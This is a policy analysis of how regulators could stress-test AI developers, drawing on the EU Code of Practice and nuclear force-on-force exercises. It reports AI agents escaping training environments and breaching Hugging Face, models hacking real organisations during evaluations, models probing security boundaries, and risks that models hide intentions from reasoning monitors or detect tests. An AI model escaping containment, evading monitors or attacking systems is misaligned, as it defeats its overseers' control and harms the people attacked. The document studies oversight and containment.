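At OpenAI's September response times, if the automatic shutdown had worked as soon as the alert came, at 15 minutes, the 600 agents would have taken 300 actions and the company would have passed. By the time of the manual stop, after about 168 minutes, they would have taken 3,360, and the company would have failed. OpenAI could also fail while meeting its August targets, which allow thirty minutes to the alert and thirty more to decide. The agents would take 1,200 actions in that hour, and the first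 half hour begins only when a concern surfaces, which may be well after the attack starts.

Freedom Bunker, a website openly suspicious of the AI companies, reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The September incident showed that a company's shutdown system can fail when it is needed, so a regulator would have to see the system work and time how long it takes.

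Regulators might reasonably hesitate to write "25 minutes" into a rule straight away. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but can encourage box-ticking and quickly go out of date. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding more specific rules over time. They assume regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed requirements. A regulator following this advice might ask each developer to justify its own time limit, then set a common one after seeing several tests.

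Broad principles are risky because almost anyone can claim to satisfy them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with high capability in a dangerous area to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before release. Two companies with very different safeguards could both claim to meet that standard. The EU Code of Practice also leaves providers to define their own acceptance criteria. The British government's AI Security Institute wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements.

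### Security against a stated attacker

To measure security, a regulator would describe an attacker, including its budget, its skills and perhaps an accomplice on the company's staff. The developer would have to show that this attacker could not steal its models. A hired team could play the attacker, as the specialists above would test the safeguards. Existing security levels for AI developers distinguish between weaker and stronger attackers.

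A pass would apply only to the attacker described in the test. A company that can keep out a criminal gang may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If the regulator chose the intelligence service, perhaps no developer would pass, and the test would not show which came closest.

The attacker might also be the company's own model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from its research systems, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The simulated attacker therefore improves with each generation of models, whereas a written description of an attacker improves only when someone revises it. But these attempts only show whether the barriers hold against existing models. A developer about to train a stronger one would need some safety margin,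 and nobody has a good way to say how much.

### Money to pay for the damage

A financial test would most closely resemble a bank stress test. The regulator would estimate the cost of the scenario in dollars, and the developer would show that it had enough funds or insurance to pay. Measuring in dollars also makes companies easy to compare.

It is hard to choose a scenario because a moderate one would cost too little and an extreme one too much. If each of the 2,400 actions in the invented example cost its victim $5,000, any frontier developer could pay the $12 million total. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. At the upper end of that range, one event could cost about as much as all 32 banks together would lose in the Federal Reserve's 2026 recession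 scenario. An insurer would have no record of similar losses to use in pricing coverage.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts some interference with other people's systems during AI training if the damage is well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer does pay. He regards unlimited damage as very different. On this view, a financial test is useful for accidents with a known upper limit, because it would compensate victims and give developers a reason to be careful. It is a poor test of readiness for a catastrophe, and it could favor a rich developer with bad controls over a careful one with little money.

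### A safety case that survives the scenario

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries adopted the method long before AI developers did, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the AI versions in light of that older practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the method as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

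In the same year, Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases and estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It said the argument should be clear and checkable, and ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It did not say how low that limit should be, partly because that depended on information it did not yet have.

OpenAI went further after its September incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or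 nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

The guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes much of the technical part. People and AI agents would review the training data, and developers would avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to hide bad intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning. Developers should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and block the run if this passes a set threshold.

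To contain the model, developers would use partly trained versions of it to look for gaps in the closed training environments. They would also store records of what agents did in a form nobody could alter. A monitoring system would call a person on duty and could pause the run automatically.

Under the operational part, a run would need approval from the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the run on 20 September, because someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The company would also need a rule for alerts that someone has acknowledged but not resolved.

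After an incident, developers would look for the root cause, write a report and publish their findings. They would also trace where the misaligned model's output went, because other training runs may have used it as data or relied on the model to grade work.

Mowshowitz thinks the full list would put the industry far ahead of where it is. But he objects that an attempted escape should count as an incident even if the developer blocks it, and he doubts the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not help with an attack by a model that customers were already using. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage, from research to public release.

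A regulator could test a safety case by prescribing a scenario in which part of its argument is wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an example.

One developer's framework, which the 2025 paper quotes, deals with the risk of a model escaping human control. The developer has to address each plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of several claims. It can claim that the model cannot act alone, consistently applies human values, or reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, or that human and AI overseers would detect and prevent the harm.

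The hospital scenario rules out the first three claims, because the model has already attacked hospitals, alone and without instructions. Only oversight remains, and the company cannot assume that its monitoring software raises the alarm. A developer whose safety case depended on the model's good values would have nothing left to show. Another developer might pass by showing that hospitals can reach its duty engineer at any hour, and that the engineer can cut off a customer without anyone's approval.

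### Documents, discussions and live tests

For most of these measures, a developer could offer documents, a discussion exercise or a live test as proof. Documents are cheap to produce and can cover every part of a company, including events too dangerous to stage. But the company writes them, and they can include only what someone has thought to examine. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use of a new model and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

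David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough unless the culture changed. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that a determined company can game any rule. An examiner should therefore give more weight to records of real incidents that cannot be altered than to a description of what staff would do.

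Recorded incidents can also test new safeguards. OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence about the alarm, though OpenAI built the system after it knew what the attack looked like. A replay cannot show whether anyone would have stopped the agents, which is the step that failed in September.

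In a discussion exercise, also called a tabletop exercise, executives talk through their response to a scenario. They may discover that two people each think the other can order a shutdown, or that nobody has a cloud company's emergency number. Freedom Bunker, citing Axios, reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have already privately gone through scenarios in which a major incident causes a public and political revolt. A discussion would be a weak test of containment time, because executives can say they would shut a system down without showing how long it would take.

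A live test would measure the time directly. An examiner could start agents on a test account late on a Saturday, without warning, and time the company's response. A live test of the automatic shutdown might have exposed the September fault before a real model did. Live tests would also be expensive, and they would harm real customers if the company had to cut them off to prove that it could.

Live tests can do worse harm. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations at an outside contractor let models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reach real organisations. The test environments had live internet access, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents hacked three organisations.

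Freedom Bunker, a weak source, traces the incidents to a single contractor. It includes the Hugging Face attack among them, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says the attack began during an internal benchmark, when models exploited an unknown flaw in the company's own systems. Freedom Bunker also reports that the contractor notified the laboratories in late July, but that the companies made their public disclosures one at a time over seven weeks. A regulator that ordered live tests would need to specify in advance who must report an accident and how soon.

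These evaluations examined models, but a live test of a company would carry the same danger if it used agents that could attack real computers. Cutting the test off from the internet reduces the danger but makes the test less realistic, since much of what slows a company down, such as an unhelpful cloud provider, is outside its own network.

The examiner could instead use a simple program that imitates an attack by sending harmless requests to a server the regulator controls. This would test the staff and the shutdown system safely, but it might not test the alarm, because part of OpenAI's monitoring looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, which a simple program doesn't have. To test everything from the alarm to the shutdown, the examiner would need to instruct a real model to make the same harmless requests, on a network that blocked every other destination.

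## What does the EU already require through its systemic risk scenarios?

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, AI developers describe how their models could cause large-scale harm and estimate how likely that is. No other law now comes closer to a stress test of AI developers. But the developers write the scenarios themselves, and nobody tests whether their staff could cope with one.

### The AI Act and the Code

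The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies ("providers") that supply a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", roughly one of the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test the model (including by trying to misuse it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that publishing a model under an open licence does not automatically remove these duties.

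The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they would have to show compliance some other way for any of their models that the Act covers.

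Signing the Code makes regulation more predictable for a company, because the European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. However, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website reproducing the text).

Scenarios appear only in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that five to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to change it. A regulator could test 15 companies one at a time, but would struggle if the threshold covered dozens more.

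### Following one risk through the Code

The full text of the chapter is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Measure 2.1 tells providers to list the systemic risks that their model could pose, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses. Every provider must include these four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier to cause or more harmful.
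- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software with little supervision. It must include loss of control on its list of risks, so Measure 2.2 requires it to write scenarios for that risk. The measure is one sentence, which requires "appropriate" scenarios in an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary adds only that a scenario is one in which the risk might materialise. The company might write that copies of the model, working as programmers on the company's own systems, move themselves to rented servers and keep running there. It could also write that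 an engineer notices within ten minutes and stops them. The chapter does not specify how severe a scenario must be, or require a timeline or a list of things the company may not assume.

The choice of scenario affects the later steps. Evaluators must draw at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so a scenario about amateurs allows a less demanding evaluation than one about professionals. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if it foresees no materially different scenario, and if benchmark scores and other evidence show no meaningful increase in risk. It then needs neither outside evaluators nor a public summary. A provider that foresees fewer scenarios would meet the first condition more easily.

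Next, the company works out how the scenario could come about (Measure 3.3) and estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). It might reason as follows. There is a 10% chance in a given year that copies of the model try to leave, and a 20% chance that they get past the barriers if they try. The alarm misses one escape in ten. When it does, there is a 50% chance that nobody notices in some other way before the copies do serious harm. The chance of serious harm by this route is

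0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001

or one in 1,000 a year. But the alarm might work and the shutdown might fail, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. If a failed shutdown leads to serious harm in 5% of the cases where the alarm sounds, this second route adds

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0009

and the total is nearly one in 500. A company that forgot the second route would underestimate the risk by almost half, even if it had every number in the first route right.

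These numbers are invented, and a real company would have trouble defending its own. The chapter does not require numbers, so a provider may instead describe the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". A reader then cannot tell whether "unlikely" means one in 20 or one in 1,000.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company might put a model in tier 1 if it can do a day's programming unaided, and in tier 2 if it can also set up a working copy of itself on a rented server. Suppose setting up a copy takes ten steps, and the new model completes four in testing.

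The company must also leave an "appropriate" safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of what the model can do, the model may improve after release, and safeguards may fail. If the company treats any model that manages six steps as tier 2, it can release the new model, which manages four. A second company that drew its line at three steps would have to treat the same model as tier 2.

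Measure 4.2 allows a provider to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. On paper this is harsher than what a bank faces after a poor stress test, since a bank with too little capital can keep lending while it stops paying dividends. However, the AI company itself decides whether it has failed.

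### What the AI Office and the public receive

The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Commitment 7 of the Safety and Security chapter requires the report to include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the size of the safety margins, the results of the risk modelling, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office may accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The chapter does not require the company to wait for the office to approve the report before releasing the model.

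One item in the report resembles a reverse stress test, because the provider has to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The imaginary company might write that its argument fails if the model manages six of the ten steps, or if someone finds a way to turn off the monitoring. If either happens, the company must update the report. An incident at another company can also be a reason to update, if the models are similar and the incident seriously undermines the justification. OpenAI's trouble in September might therefore have been a reason for Google or Anthropic to update their reports.

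The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, providers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything commercially sensitive or useful to an attacker. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so a provider could leave the scenario out.

Many of the chapter's requirements also depend on release. The provider must do the full assessment at least before a model goes on sale. During development, it runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, and deepens the assessment if the results warrant it. OpenAI's September incident happened in a training run, so the company might not yet have had to produce a complete scenario for that model.

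The chapter sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents, but none for stopping the model. A provider must tell the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems, ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. In the hospital attack described earlier, 20 hospitals would have lost their records by the first morning, and the first report might not arrive until the following night.

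### Comparison with a bank stress test

| | American bank stress test | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the scenario | Federal Reserve | Each provider |
| Same scenario for every firm | Yes | No |
| Required severity | Severe but plausible | "Appropriate" |
| Pass line | Minimum capital ratio, the same for every bank | Each provider's own tiers and safety margins |
| Who calculates the result | Federal Reserve | The provider, usually with some outside evaluators |
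| What the public sees | Each bank's result | A summary, with sensitive parts removed |

A provider following the Code estimates how likely the whole chain of events is, from the attempted escape to the serious harm. In a stress test, the regulator would instead assume that the copies had tried to leave, got past the barriers and set off no alarm, and then watch whether anyone noticed in time. The 50% in the provider's calculation is a guess about how the company's staff would behave, which a stress test would replace with an observation. The test would give the regulator no information about the other three numbers, which the Code at least requires the provider to consider.

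Results under the Code are hard to compare. If two providers both report that their loss-of-control risk is acceptable, one may have written a severe scenario and set a strict risk threshold while the other did neither. The AI Office can see the difference by reading both reports closely, since it receives them almost entirely unredacted. Outside reviewers have only the summaries and whatever companies publish voluntarily or under US state disclosure laws.

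Companies' own accounts of how they follow the Code can show that they have a practice to match each measure, but readers would need to see the scenarios themselves to judge whether the scenarios were demanding. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published such an account just before enforcement began.

Independent comparisons have a similar limit. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. This helps show how much of the Code was new to the industry, but a reviewer would need the AI Office's copies of the scenarios to grade their quality.

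### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from providers and, if their answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also force a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to cooperate with an evaluation, as The EU AI Act Newsletter explains. These powers are much stronger than those American regulators have over AI developers, and they would give a stress test consequences if the EU ran one.

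The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq and 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission has not named the companies that received it. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, adds that those whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under the Act.

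By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 says the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most companies were answering questions about copyright and training data. Receiving a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. Mondaq does not list scenarios or acceptance criteria among the subjects, so it is unclear whether the AI Office has yet challenged a provider's choice of either.

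The AI Office also discusses the Code with its signatories in a Signatory Taskforce, which it set up in February 2026 and chairs, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt partly with how providers could improve their risk assessments with data on what customers do with a model. Such data could make scenarios more realistic, for example by showing a company that customers let its model run for days without checking it, when its scenario assumes hourly checks.

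The same meeting covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety frameworks. These clauses let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one, on the reasoning that its own model adds little risk. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wants companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* notes that the office has not settled on a method for deciding when a competitor's model is less safe.

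This matters for anyone who wants to turn the Code into a stress test. A bank's minimum capital ratio does not fall when a rival starts making reckless loans. If it did, banks could lower one another's minimums without asking the regulator.

### Should every provider face the same scenario?

Common scenarios would make providers' results comparable, and the AI Office may soon be better placed to write them than any single company. It receives incident reports from every signatory, so it can learn that two companies had the same kind of failure even if neither knows about the other's. It also receives forecasts, since Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires each provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger tier it has reached so far. A dozen such estimates would greatly help the Office decide which capabilities to assume in next year's scenario,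 although it would have to disguise any company's confidential plans.

Provider-written scenarios have advantages too, apart from drawing on inside knowledge. Fifteen companies working separately will probably think of some dangers that one office would miss. Their products also differ, so a common scenario about shutting a model down would be routine for some providers but impossible for one that had published its model for anyone to download. And if the regulator wrote every scenario, a company might feel entitled to ignore any danger not on the official list.

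When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting also praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them. They wrote that nobody had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They wanted a foresight unit and 100 people on the AI safety team. The office has since gained a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel could help write scenarios, but advisers are not a substitute for full-time staff who can revise a scenario in a week.

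The office may also get better information from inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. This could include access to monitoring systems and incident records. Evaluators with that access could tell whether a provider's loss-of-control scenario avoided the company's real weaknesses, which would answer part of the objection to letting providers write their own scenarios.

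The current Code gives the AI Office a weak way to introduce common scenarios. When providers list their risks, they must consider relevant information from the office and its scientific panel. The office could therefore send every signatory the same scenario, but signatories would only have to consider it, and companies that had not signed could ignore it. Requiring a result would probably mean changing the Code. The drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

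A revised Code could keep the providers' own scenarios and add one common scenario for each of the four compulsory risks. For loss of control, the office could measure how long containment takes, at least for providers that run their models on computers they can shut down. For weapons, it could measure how much effort specialists needed to get past the safeguards. Manipulation would be harder to score, because it might take months to establish that a model had changed what millions of people believed, and there may be no single moment when the provider should have stopped it.

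## Could AI developers' security be tested as nuclear plants' security is?

Private guards protect America's commercial nuclear power plants, and every few years a team of mock attackers tries to fight past them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses the plants, has run these force-on-force exercises since 1991. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency knows of no other federal regulator that runs such exercises at private sites, though the energy and defence departments use the same method.

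The exercises are closer to what an AI regulator would need than bank stress tests are, because examiners watch a company's people and equipment respond to a mock attack instead of calculating the result.

### Choosing the attacker

The regulator first defines the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. This definition is called the design basis threat. The NRC wrote the first one in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993, and made the definition tougher in 2003 because of the September 11 attacks. Each plant's owner then writes a plan to defeat these attackers, and the NRC must approve it.

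The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the 2003 revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). According to the report, the NRC gathers no intelligence of its own. Its staff read reports from the intelligence agencies and use a screening tool to decide which terrorist capabilities belong in the threat. For example, they based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world. The staff consult other agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry, and the NRC's commissioners make the final decision.

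Only part of the result is public. The regulation in NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires plants to prepare for several groups attacking from several directions, attackers willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs are in separate documents that only cleared people with a need to know may read. The NRC can update those documents without changing the regulation, as long as the new details fit the regulation's wording.

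Choosing the attacker takes a lot of judgement, even with good intelligence. Several commenters on the 2007 regulation wanted plants to face 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The NRC replied that an official American report on terrorism had counted four separate hijackings, not one attack by 19 people. The FBI had counted one act by four teams. The same event could therefore support a figure of 19 or about five.

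Money may also have affected the 2003 threat. GAO found the process generally logical, but the staff dropped certain weapons after meeting with the industry. Companies had argued that defending against those weapons would be prohibitively expensive, or that only an enemy of the United States would use them, so the government should defend against them. NRC officials said further analysis had caused the changes. GAO did not claim otherwise, but thought the process gave the appearance of industry influence.

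The commissioners also removed two weapons that their staff thought attackers could plausibly use, because they did not think it reasonable to expect private guards to defend against them. They had no written criteria for what was reasonable, and NRC officials told GAO that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later argued in court that the threat should not depend on what private guards can reasonably handle.

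The NRC did change one part of the process. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, its intelligence analysts now finish their initial assessment before anyone asks the industry for its views.

An AI regulator would face the same two decisions. It would have to judge what today's thieves can do, which is a factual question, and decide which of them the company must stop by itself, which is a question of money and responsibility. If the regulator published only its final description of the threat, nobody could tell whether it left out an attack because the attack was unlikely or because the defence was expensive. It would be better to record the two decisions separately, even if part of the first had to stay secret, so that the government would at least know which attacks no company was preparing for.

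### Running the attack

The inspectors need to know what the guards must protect. A reactor has backup systems, so attackers usually have to destroy several things to cause a disaster. The NRC uses the term "target set" for the smallest combination that would be enough. Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and operators can also open a valve by hand to let in water from a tank. The two pumps and the valve form a target set, and if the attackers destroy only two of the three, the reactor stays cool. Plants identify their own target sets, and the NRC reviews them.

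The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an exercise worked in 2025. On a first visit, inspectors walk round the site to learn how many guards there are and where they stand. They also use a mock-up of the site to talk through several attacks with the plant's staff, including what the police would do. With help from active-duty special forces soldiers, they then design attacks aimed at the weaknesses they found.

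On the second visit, a mock adversary force carries out those attacks, using electronic equipment instead of real bullets and explosives. The plant must provide two sets of guards, one to fight the mock attackers and another to protect the site as usual.

The exercise is "effective" if the guards succeed in carrying out the plant's approved strategy. It is "marginal" if they save the target set as a whole but the attackers destroy part of it first, and "ineffective" if the guards do not show that the strategy works. A fourth grade, "indeterminate", is for exercises that were distorted in some way. The NRC may use it even when the guards win, if they won by improvising in a way the strategy did not anticipate, because it wants to know whether the strategy would work again.

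When an exercise reveals a deficiency, the inspectors stay at the plant until stopgap measures are in place (NRC, 2013). The NRC then reviews the plant's long-term plan to fix the problem and may issue violations. A plant with bad enough findings could in theory be ordered to shut down, but every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a "green" finding, the mildest of four grades. The inspectors' presence probably does more than the grade to get a weakness fixed quickly.

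### Results and complaints

In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed serious weaknesses at many plants. The tests were also less consistent then. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, each site had a test about every eight years, and the mock attackers often included the plant's own guards, guards from other plants or state police. Since late 2004, the NRC has tested every site once every three years and required the mock attackers to meet standards of fitness, shooting and tactics.

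The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) counts 136 inspections from the start of the program through 2010. Each included about three mock attacks, for a total of roughly 400, and ten of these (about 2.5%) destroyed a complete target set. The latest annual results, which the NRC (2026) sent to Congress in June, cover 18 inspections and 33 exercises during 2025. Thirty exercises were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather and a government shutdown cancelled three more.

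Two failures in a year are too few to show a trend, and an "ineffective" exercise is not quite the same as a destroyed target set. The success rate of about 90% is also hard to judge. Plants have spent heavily on security (the industry estimated more than $1.2 billion between 2001 and 2006), which presumably improved their defences, but outsiders can't see how strong the mock attackers were.

Critics have also complained that the plants know when the attack is coming. The NRC says it gives notice for safety and so that plants can arrange the second set of guards. This is reasonable when armed people will be moving around a nuclear site at night, but it means that an exercise shows only how well the guards perform when they are ready. Guards might also learn the attackers' plan in advance. GAO's auditors watched three inspections and saw a lapse that might have revealed the plan to a plant's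 guards. NRC officials replied that they had told inspectors to look for signs of advance knowledge.

Another complaint is that the nuclear industry contracts the mock attackers, although the NRC writes the specifications for them. To limit the conflict of interest, the NRC requires the attackers to be separate from the plant's guards, controls the design of the exercise, and has special forces soldiers judge the performance of both sides. This seems workable as long as the NRC is in charge during the exercise.

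### Reforms since 2025

The NRC is moving to give up much of that control. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the agency, and the following February its staff proposed changes to the exercises in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). An ineffective exercise would no longer count as a finding by itself, and the NRC would drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Plants could choose to write the attack scenario themselves, but the NRC would still pick the target sets, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and would have to approve the scenario.

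The staff argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset, in which plants disputed the scenarios instead of learning from them. They also pointed out that simulations and time-outs can distort a result. The industry's trade association agreed that the exercises should focus on improvement. The staff also acknowledged that scenarios written by plants could vary in quality, that the public might doubt the NRC's independence, and that plants might seem less accountable for fixing their weaknesses.

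The paper also announced a scoring method that would limit how many of the attackers' possible capabilities one scenario may combine. The industry is developing the method, and the NRC will evaluate it. Inspectors will also stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary.

In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved the new treatment of results and the option for plants to write scenarios, and went further than the staff had asked. From 2026 to 2028, the NRC will run one exercise at each site instead of two and inspect another that the plant runs. After that, it will only observe one exercise that the plant runs. The commissioners also expect plants to stop relying on mock attackers and laser equipment that the NRC provides. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security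 programs* (2026) summarises the change as plants leading the drills while the NRC watches.

Federal law still requires the NRC to evaluate security at least every three years, including through force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable. It also requires the agency to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results. That will be harder if a plant designs the attack, supplies the attackers and employs the defenders, because the observers may not know which weaknesses the plant chose not to test. The commissioners have told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly, but easier exercises could hide a decline.

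Security tests for AI developers could be modeled on the 2025 or the 2029 version of this system. The NRC is reducing its role after two decades in which plants usually passed. No regulator has a similar record for AI developers, several of which had serious security incidents in 2026, so the 2025 version is the better starting point.

### Who would attack an AI developer?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has done much of the work needed for a design basis threat. Its 2024 report is about protecting a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and estimated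 which could carry out each attack. It then defined five security levels, one for each class.

| Security level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly those of states |
| SL5 | The same organisations' highest-priority operations |

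The levels describe attackers, but each company currently decides for itself which ones it must stop. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, aimed to make the company "highly protected" against most theft attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It included state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods. That would put the policy at about SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level thieves later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

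The EU Code of Practice makes this kind of choice compulsory. Each provider of the most advanced models must set a security goal naming the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the provider expects. The goal must also take account of what the provider's models can do now and are likely to be able to do soon. The Code does not explicitly list state attackers. A provider that says it expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service must prepare for one, which gives it some reason not to say so.

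The Code lets each provider set its own security goal, as if each nuclear plant wrote its own design basis threat. A provider with a weak model therefore does not have to build defences suited to a strong one. But goals that providers set themselves are as hard to compare as the scenarios they write, and a company that narrowly failed to stop spies could look worse than one that only tried to stop criminals.

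### When the attacker is a state

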